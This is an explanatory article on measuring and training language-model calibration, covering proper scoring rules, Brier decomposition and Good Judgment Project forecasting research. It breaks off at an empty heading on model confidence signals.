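# Training Language Models to Know the Boundaries of Their Own Knowledge

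## What does it mean for a model to know what it does not know?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and answers questions by continuing the text a user gives it. Researchers say that such a model knows the boundaries of its knowledge when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and when it declines questions it cannot answer. This definition doesn't require self-awareness, and anyone can check whether a model meets it by collecting its answers and counting how often it is right and how often it declines.

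Two bodies of research bear on how to teach a model to know what it does not know. Machine-learning researchers have tried to train models directly to state their confidence accurately and to refuse when they don't know the answer. Some years earlier, psychologists ran forecasting tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on political and economic events, and then studied what the most accurate volunteers did differently. Both groups measure success with the same few tools, most of them from weather forecasting.

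### How a model answers and how it can show doubt

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the answer so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the probability the model gave to the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Long answers get small products just because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often use a per-token average instead.

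Token probability is an imperfect signal because it measures how likely a string of words is, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, a model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" even when it has no doubt about the capital. The signal is distorted further when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the token probabilities of one such model's final answers and found that they were inflated, because the model had typically committed to an answer during its reasoning.

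A model can also write its confidence down ("80% sure"), which researchers call verbalized confidence. It can hedge, or abstain by saying something like "I don't know". These signals need not agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be trustworthy while its written percentages are not, or the reverse, and that chatbot users see only the text. Written confidence also shifts with the phrasing of the prompt, and it conflates whether the model's internal state carries information about a likely error with whether the model puts that information into words accurately.

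### A missing fact and an open event

A model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact that people know, or because nobody knows the answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the first case "model-specific unknown knowledge" and the second "model-agnostic unknown knowledge". It distinguishes both from facts that a model has learned but produces only when the question is worded in certain ways.

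Language models very often lack the facts needed to answer questions about less familiar topics. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. It counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown. Moving from a 12-billion-parameter model to a 31-billion-parameter one in the same family nearly doubled the number of known facts but still left at least 80% unknown. The models also did not reliably admit when they didn't know a fact. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5% of the facts it did not know when asked in Arabic but on only 5.0% when asked in English, so its hedging must depend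 on something besides whether it knows the answer.

More information may not remove a model's uncertainty about an event whose outcome is still open. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no additional training data or context would let a model improve on a 50% probability for heads. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce. Most questions about the future involve both. A month before an election, better polling would remove some of the doubt about the result but not all of it.

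A good answer depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the model is missing a fact, it can look it up or decline to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty and abstention for aleatoric uncertainty. Abstention suits an ambiguous question better than a forecast. A refusal doesn't help someone who asks how likely a ceasefire is, but they can use an estimate such as "about 20%" even though nobody can yet know the outcome.

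It makes sense to assign a probability to an answer even when it is already right or wrong. Damani and colleagues explain in a footnote that once a model has given its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which it is. The same arithmetic therefore applies to trivia, where the event is "this answer is correct", and to forecasting an election, where the event is an outcome that may or may not happen.

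### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so no single answer can show whether a model is calibrated.

The usual measure for language models is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so a perfect score is zero. The result depends on where the evaluator draws the bin edges, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify that choice.

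A worse problem with ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence scores don't help a reader decide which answers to double-check. For example, a model that is right on 70% of a set of questions and attaches "70%" to every answer has perfect calibration and an ECE of zero. A weather forecast that repeats the historical frequency of rain every day has the same problem. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such forecasts as "calibrated by construction" but often lacking sharpness, meaning that they give middling probabilities when a better forecaster would give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

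The constant 70% lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win that bet, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a well-calibrated model that halved every percentage it stated would keep its AUROC but become poorly calibrated.

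A real system's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones yet be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Damani and colleagues tested several ways of reading confidence from one model's answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. The model was right 63% of the time. The average token probability of the answer separated right from wrong fairly well (AUROC 0.72) but was far too high (ECE 0.36). A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was better calibrated (ECE 0.10) but separated right from wrong hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Training can also improve calibration without improving this separation. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tracked a model whose training rewarded calibration and found that its ECE fell but its AUROC did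 not rise. An ECE reported alone is therefore a reason for suspicion.

### Scoring a stated probability

In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a single score that reflects both properties. He worried that forecasters would game any scoring method that rewarded something other than an honest forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better.

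Two versions of the Brier score are in use. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sums the squared gaps over all possible outcomes, such as both rain and no rain, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. Work on language models mostly counts only the squared gap for "this answer is correct", which runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half as large for yes-or-no questions. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the first version and 0.21 on the second. All Brier scores from here to the end of the next part use the 0 to 1 version.

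Suppose the true probability that an answer is correct is p, and the model reports q. With probability p the loss is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so misreporting always worsens the expected score by that amount. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report does strictly worse, as is the case here.

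Many natural-looking rules fail the test. One example is to penalize a forecaster by the distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes 70% then expects to lose 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting right answers is a subtler case. Gneiting and Raftery class this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. It never punishes an honest report, but it treats 51% and 99% alike, so it gives no reason to prefer the honest one. The common practice of rewarding models only for correct answers has the same flaw.

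Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets seven right. Each right answer receives a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81, so its Brier score, the average penalty, is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If it had stated 70% each time, it would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of 0.2, the amount by which its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Stating 50% each time would also have scored 0.25, because the Brier score penalizes 20 points of underconfidence as much as 20 points of overconfidence.

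The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. In the form where lower is better, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme claims much more heavily when they are wrong. A wrong answer scores 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%, while the Brier score for the same errors rises only from 0.81 to 0.98 to 1. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares the infinite loss to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The choice between the two scores depends on whether one regards false certainty as a large error or a disqualifying one.

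### What the score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the split using only subtraction. The derivation uses three scores. The first is for the forecasts as issued. The second is for the same forecasts after recalibration, which replaces each stated value with the fraction of claims at that value that came true. The third is for a forecaster who always states the overall base rate.

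- *Reliability* is the issued score minus the recalibrated score: what miscalibration cost. Lower is better, so the name misleads.
- *Resolution* is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score: what was gained by telling cases apart. Higher is better.
- *Uncertainty* is the base-rate score itself, which equals f(1 − f) if a share f of the claims comes true.

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the ten answers at 90%, that is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25. Resolution is zero because the model gives every answer the same confidence, which cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the table's third pattern for the same ten answers, the model gives 90% confidence to five, all correct, and 40% to the other five, of which two are correct.

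| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier (0 to 1) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% on five, 40% on five | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.125 | 0.39 |

The constant 70% has the best ECE, but the third pattern is far better on both proper scores and is plainly the one a user would want.

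Discrimination is the harder of the two skills to acquire. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that reliability can in principle always be corrected statistically afterwards. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, they can be relabelled as 70%. Relabelling can't add resolution, because the forecasts must already contain the information about which cases differ. A respectable ECE can therefore mean little. The HotpotQA classifier had one, but its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 it would have got by stating 63% for every answer.

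The split also guards against a misreading of published results. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fifteen commercial models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and attached a probability to each answer. The best Brier score was 0.103, and five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. That comparison is unfair to the models, because one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated yet scores 0.24. The guesser scores better only because its outcomes are easier to predict, since 75% of its answers are wrong. However, the uncertainty term cannot exceed 0.25, so a higher score, such as the 0.367 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, must reflect miscalibration.

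A human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, got 82.7%, yet their Brier scores were almost equal at 0.105 and 0.103. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, they would have scored 0.208 and 0.143. Varying their confidence by question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and the model's by 0.04. This is only one volunteer, and some questions were designed to be unanswerable, which makes it easy to see where low confidence is appropriate. Still, the example shows how a model can match a person's score by getting more answers right, even if it is worse at telling which of its answers to doubt.

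Developers rarely publish the calibration figures that would settle such questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration in any of the reports.

### Scoring people on the same questions

When a model answers trivia, the uncertainty term depends on how much the model knows, so two models have different baselines even on identical questions. In a forecasting tournament, everyone assigns probabilities to the same events with the same outcomes, so the uncertainty term is the same for every forecaster. Differences in score then come from calibration, discrimination, and luck.

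The best-known of these contests was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored for four years. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes its hundreds of questions, on subjects from elections and regime change to the eurozone crisis and the spread of disease. Forecasters could change their forecasts daily until a question closed. The organisers computed a Brier score (on the 0 to 2 scale) for each day, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions, so a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week.

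Luck makes it hard to learn anything from such scores. MacKay considers a forecaster whose probabilities for even-odds events are always ten points off. The expected penalty for this error is only 0.01 per question on the 0 to 1 version of the score. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities, and over 400 questions the chance falls to about 2%. MacKay won a departmental World Cup tournament of 64 matches by 0.002 and concludes that the win was probably luck. The government-sponsored contests ran long enough, and scored enough people (thousands of volunteers), to reveal lasting differences in skill. They also recorded every forecast and revision, so researchers could compare the scores with what the forecasters had done.

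## Which habits went with accuracy in forecasting tournaments?

Five university-based research groups competed in the IARPA program, and the Good Judgment Project won. Its organisers, among them the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, collected forecasts from volunteers between 2011 and 2015. They gave the volunteers psychological tests beforehand and assigned some of them at random to training or to teams. Using the test results and the record of revisions, they and their colleagues described good forecasters as people who use fine-grained probabilities, revise often in small steps, and are open to evidence against their own views. The evidence linking these habits to accuracy is uneven and mostly correlational.

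### How the Good Judgment Project ran

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of the tournament in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American (76%) and male (83%), and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

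IARPA chose the 199 questions used in those two years. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and another was whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters chose which ones to answer. Anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions in a season earned $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy, and the best scorers appeared on leaderboards.

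The project used the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in the same experimental group, so answering was worthwhile only if you expected to beat that average. For their research, the organisers dropped these filled-in scores. They standardised the real ones, subtracting each question's average score and dividing by the spread, because otherwise a forecaster could look skilled just by picking easy questions.

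In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, or to join a team that shared news and argued over reasons on a website. A further group traded in a prediction market. In the second year, the researchers kept only the more effective versions, probability training and teams, and compared them with no training and working alone. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often events of the same kind (the comparison class) had happened before, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence.

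At the end of each season, the organisers called the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them together in small teams for the next season. Their accuracy did not fall towards the average, as it would have if they had ranked highly only by luck.

### Behaviour predicted accuracy better than traits did

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked for predictors of accuracy among 743 people who took part in both years of a forecasting tournament and made at least 30 forecasts. The group's average Brier score was 0.30, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), while giving equal probabilities to all outcomes would have scored 0.53. Differences in skill persisted over time. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation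 apart for the rest of the two years.

The table shows how strongly each predictor correlated with accuracy. A positive number means that a higher value went with better forecasts.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Pattern-recognition test (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
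| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the differences in accuracy between people. Training and teams explained about 12%, and two behaviours, revising and deliberating, explained 29%. All seven predictors together explained 41%, though Mellers and colleagues expect that figure to shrink in a new sample. The traits may look weak because the volunteers were alike, and a trait can't explain much in a group where nearly everyone has it. On a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, the volunteers averaged 2.10 out of 3, about the same as students at MIT.

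The strongest correlation in the table, between frequent revision and accuracy, also needs careful interpretation because events become easier to predict as the deadline approaches. People who return to a question therefore have an advantage over those who answer early and leave. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of frequent revision disappeared, but the other predictors remained as strong.

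*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) provides a partial check on these findings, using 326 volunteers and 188 questions from the first season of a later IARPA contest. Intelligence again predicted accuracy. The full set of tests and demographic details accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Accuracy on the earlier half of the questions correlated only 0.36 to 0.40 with accuracy on the later half, but luck could affect their scores much more because these volunteers answered an average of 14 questions each, compared with 121 in the earlier study. As results came in, a forecaster's record became a better guide to future accuracy than any of the tests.

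### Granularity: how much the finer numbers were worth

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce the question of whether rounding a forecaster's probabilities makes them less accurate, which the tournament data could answer. Intelligence officials often defend vague wording by saying that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in world politics. If they are right, rounding should do no harm, and it might even help by reducing overconfidence.

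The data were 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, and the test had three steps.

1. Score the forecasts as people made them. Friedman and colleagues used the 0 to 1 version of the Brier score.
2. Divide the probability scale into bins and replace every forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, everything from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%. A forecast on a boundary, such as 50% when there are two bins, goes up or down at random.
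3. Score the rounded forecasts and express the change as a percentage of the original score.

Rounding can help or hurt a single forecast. Suppose one person says 96%, another says 70%, and the event happens. Rounding to three bins turns both forecasts into 83.3%, which worsens the first person's score from 0.0016 to 0.028 and improves the second's from 0.09 to 0.028. Only a large number of forecasts can show whether the original differences carried information. The researchers averaged scores within each question before comparing them, so their sample size was effectively 380 questions. Treating all 888,328 forecasts as independent would have overstated the evidence, since many were revisions by the same person.

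They chose the numbers of bins to match the language of intelligence reports. Phrases like "we judge" mean little more than that something is more likely than not, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins. Official guidelines have also used seven verbal categories, which were equal in width at first but have been narrower at the extremes since 2015. The table gives the average loss of accuracy across questions, with the median in brackets.

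| Forecasters | Original Brier score (0 to 1) | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven categories, narrow at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
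| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Rounding forecasts to two or three levels clearly loses information, even for untrained people. The case against seven well-placed categories is much weaker. For forecasters as a whole, seven categories worsened a score of 0.153 by 0.7%, or about 0.001, which is statistically reliable but has almost no practical importance. The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their scores were small to begin with. They scored 0.032 or lower on half of the questions, so a small absolute loss there is a large percentage.

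Rounding to a midpoint erases the difference between forecasts of 1% and 12%, and it raises the 1% forecast to 7%, which spoils its calibration. To check that the result did not depend on using midpoints, the researchers also rounded to the average of the forecasts in each bin, and the findings held. With seven equal bins, superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale, and the average loss ranged from 1.8% for forecasts near 50% to 85.8% for those near 0% or 100%.

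Other forecasters tended to be overconfident when they gave near-certain forecasts. Rounding these forecasts towards the middle improved the score on the median question by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under the logarithmic score, which punishes false certainty more. Mellers and colleagues (2014) also found that when forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

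Friedman and colleagues estimated how many probability levels a person can use by finding the smallest number of bins at which rounding forecasts no longer caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. For a forecaster of average skill who was not a superforecaster, their regression implies about four. These thresholds depend on how much someone forecast, because a longer record makes a small loss easier to detect, so they understate what less active people could do. The results don't support the popular idea that the best forecasters can tell 62% from 63%.

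Precise-looking numbers were not in themselves a sign of skill. About three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, effort, training and teamwork, people who more often gave numbers other than multiples of ten did not have a higher threshold in the rounding test. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference either. The project also never randomly assigned some volunteers to answer in words and others in percentages, so the rounding test shows that good forecasters' finer distinctions contained information, but not that asking for finer numbers makes anyone more accurate.

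### Updating: often, and in small steps

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) extends the study of revision to all four seasons and separates three meanings of "changing your mind". In its example, an imaginary forecaster estimates the chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020. She starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, then raises her estimate to 45% and finally lowers it to 9%.

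- *Update frequency* is the number of forecasts on a question, including the first but leaving out any that repeat the previous number. Hers is 3.
- *Update magnitude* is the average size of the changes, ignoring direction. She moved 20 points and then 36, so hers is 28 percentage points.
- *Confirmation propensity* is the share of all forecasts that re-enter the old number. One of her four did, which makes 25%. Someone who never returns to the question has confirmed nothing in this sense.

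The main analysis covered 481 questions and 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They averaged 2.0 forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one revision, and moved 20 points at a time. Confirmations made up 19% of their forecasts. A separate group of 175 superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time. The difference between the groups may not be due to skill alone, because the superforecasters had all been trained and worked in elite teams.

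Forecasters were consistent in these habits. When Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.98 for update frequency, 0.79 for update magnitude and 0.75 for accuracy. An organisation could therefore learn something about a new forecaster from their pattern of revisions before any question had closed.

The researchers measured habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, over 50 different splits, so that an odd run of events would not affect both measurements. An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted Brier score of 0.36 (on a scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better). The predicted score improved to 0.33 with 2.8 forecasts per question and worsened to 0.39 with 1.1. Step size mattered as much, with predicted scores of 0.33 for steps of 10 points and 0.39 for steps of 31. Confirmation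 mattered less, with 0.35 for people who almost never re-entered a number and 0.37 for those who did so 37% of the time.

Forecasters who made small, frequent updates had a better Brier score (0.292) than those who made large, infrequent ones (0.432). Splitting the score into calibration, discrimination and uncertainty attributes 0.021 of the 0.140 gap to better calibration and 0.119 to better discrimination. The small, frequent updaters were mainly better at telling which events would happen, a skill that forecasters cannot gain by adjusting their stated percentages.

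Small steps are partly a sign that a forecaster started close to the right answer, so their link with accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters should move in small steps. The link was strongest for first forecasts, which were made before any updating, and only about a third as strong for last forecasts. If an event never happens, someone who opened at 10% has to move only ten points to reach the right answer, while someone who opened at 60% has to move sixty. How often forecasters updated had no relationship with the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones.

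A simulation supports the same conclusion. The researchers took each person's real sequence of forecasts and recalculated it as if every step had been up to 30% smaller or larger. With steps 30% larger, the forecaster in the Assad example would have gone from 25% to 51% and ended at about 4% instead of 9%. Shrinking everyone's steps made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, which suggests that small steps were not themselves the cause of accuracy. Steps 20 to 30% larger improved scores by only 0.3% on average, so people had been moving by nearly the right amount. By comparison, people who habitually took small steps had an average final score of 0.22, against 0.29 for those who took large ones (lower is better). Atanasov and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to make small updates.

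They also compared the forecasts with a benchmark from probability theory. If a forecaster starts at probability p and weighs all later evidence correctly, the squared changes in her forecast should add up on average to p(1 − p), counting the final jump to 0% or 100% when the outcome is known. In the Assad example, the benchmark is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.13 and, since Assad was still president on the deadline, 0.008. They total 0.178, so her changes are about as large as they should be. In the real data, people who took large steps exceeded the benchmark by 0.074 on average, and people who took small steps exceeded it by only 0.006. This suggests that people who took large steps were overreacting, whereas the simulation suggests slight underreaction. The two results are compatible because the simulation scores only where a forecaster ended up, while the benchmark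 counts every change, including swings that later reversed.

The pattern may not hold for other kinds of question. Of the questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with no change, so on a question about whether something will happen by a certain date, a forecaster can do well by starting with a low probability and lowering it as the days pass. When the researchers excluded questions where that strategy works, the estimated effect of step size fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant, though only 165 people had answered enough of the remaining questions to be included. Atanasov and colleagues also name sports and drug trials as fields where a single piece of news can justify a large change in a forecast. Among superforecasters, small steps predicted accuracy as strongly as in the main sample, but the link between accuracy and how often people updated was weaker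 and statistically uncertain, possibly because someone who already revises a forecast five times gains little from a sixth revision.

### Open-mindedness and the search for information

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is a disposition to weigh new evidence against a favoured belief, spend enough time on a problem before giving up, and consider other people's opinions carefully. The idea comes from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) includes the short scale that the Good Judgment Project also used. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of seven statements.

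Respondents score higher if they agree with three of the statements, which are that people should consider evidence against their beliefs, that they should revise beliefs in the light of new evidence, and that letting an opposing argument convince you shows good character. They score lower if they agree with the other four. One is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", and the rest favour relying on intuition, persevering in a belief despite the evidence, and disregarding evidence that conflicts with it. All seven concern how people *ought* to think, so a high score shows that someone endorses open-mindedness, but not that they practise it.

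Haran and colleagues ran three online experiments to find out what high scorers do differently. In the first, 183 people saw a few dozen coloured balls or other objects for four seconds, then had to say which type was most common and how many objects there were in total. They could look again as often as they wanted before answering. People with higher AOT scores looked more often and gave more accurate answers. Need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking), grit and the urge to find the best option did not predict accuracy. The extra looking fully accounted for the link between AOT and picking the right type, and partly accounted for the link between AOT and estimating the total.

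In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 220 people two, five or eight looks instead of letting them choose how many to take, and AOT no longer predicted accuracy. High scorers were apparently no better than others at using the information once they had it. But the experiment could not test the part of AOT that concerns fairness to opposing evidence, because nobody starts out attached to a belief about the number of balls on a screen.

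In the third experiment, two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season. They could request up to ten facts about each game, such as a team's recent results. People with higher AOT scores again asked for more facts, and they did better on the six games that the team with the better record won. The other four games were upsets, so the facts were misleading. On those games, people who had read more facts did worse, and high AOT scores brought no benefit.

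In the tournament, AOT correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.10, which means it explained about 1% of the differences between forecasters. The volunteers averaged 5.9 out of 7 on the scale, so there were few closed-minded people to compare with, and seven questions measure the trait only roughly. Atanasov and colleagues also put AOT in a regression with updating habits, training, intelligence and political knowledge. Its coefficient was −0.012 (95% interval −0.034 to 0.010), where negative values mean better accuracy. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, had a coefficient of −0.064, about twice the size of even the favourable end of AOT's interval.

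Open-mindedness could still improve accuracy indirectly, despite that result. In the same data, people with higher AOT scores updated more often, although their updates were no smaller. If open-mindedness improves forecasts by leading people to look for news more often, a regression that already includes update frequency will attribute the improvement to frequency. This would fit the experiments, in which AOT had its effect through the search for information. But the evidence is weak, because AOT had almost no correlation (0.05) with the number of forecasts per question in Mellers and colleagues' 2015 sample.

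### Which of these links are causal

The project assigned only training and team membership at random, so the evidence for a causal effect on accuracy is strongest for these two. Both helped. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that in the second year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score (0 to 2 scale) of 0.46 for forecasts in a question's first week and 0.26 in its last, compared with 0.38 and 0.16 for untrained people in teams. Training lowered the scores of people working alone to 0.42 and 0.24. That is an impressive improvement from a lesson of under an hour, and it lasted for months. Training and teams improved both calibration and discrimination.

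The superforecasters' scores were even better, at 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. But the organisers put all the top performers into elite teams and kept no comparable group outside them, so nobody can tell how much of their later success came from working in those teams rather than from their own ability.

Nobody randomly assigned the habits, but training gives some indirect evidence about whether they improve accuracy, because it changed them without telling anyone to take small steps. Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters' steps were 12% smaller than untrained forecasters'. Trained forecasters also updated 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. In a statistical analysis, the smaller steps accounted for an estimated 29% of the benefit of training, with a wide margin of error (9 to 55%), and the extra updates accounted for 17%, with a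 margin that included zero.

That analysis assumes that nothing else links a person's step size to their accuracy, which random assignment to training doesn't guarantee. The quality of the first forecast is one likely link. Teaching people to start from base rates should improve their first forecasts, which leaves less to correct and so leads to smaller steps. Smaller steps would then appear to be how training improved accuracy, even if they contributed nothing. The simulation supports this reading, since making people's steps smaller without improving their starting points made their final forecasts worse.

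The evidence that frequent updating improves accuracy is stronger, because frequent updaters' advantage appeared after the first forecast, when revisions could have produced it. But frequent updaters also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics to begin with. They may have revised often because they kept learning things, in which case re-entering numbers without reading anything new would achieve little. Consistent with this, people who returned to a question only to repeat their old number were, if anything, less accurate. Researchers could test the effect of updating directly by prompting a random half of forecasters to revisit their questions every week. A second experiment would have to vary how much new information forecasters saw on those visits.

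## Do models hold better information about their errors than they report?

A language model's token probabilities and activations usually separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. The advantage is smaller than the published calibration figures suggest, and researchers disagree about why it exists.

### Reading confidence without asking for it

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions. Each option has a short label such as "B", so the probabilities of the labels give a distribution over the answers, regardless of how the model might have worded them. These probabilities are usually too extreme in chat models. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant (the temperature) before turning them into probabilities. If two options have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability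 of 98%, and a temperature of 4 lowers that to 73%. Researchers pick the temperature that gives the best calibration on questions whose answers they know.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 90%. This method needs no answer key and works on commercial systems, most of which don't reveal their internal probabilities (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026). But it takes many times the computation of a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

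A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict, from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as they process text), whether an answer is right. Training one requires a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. If the probe does well on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it.

### The 2022 results and what has changed since

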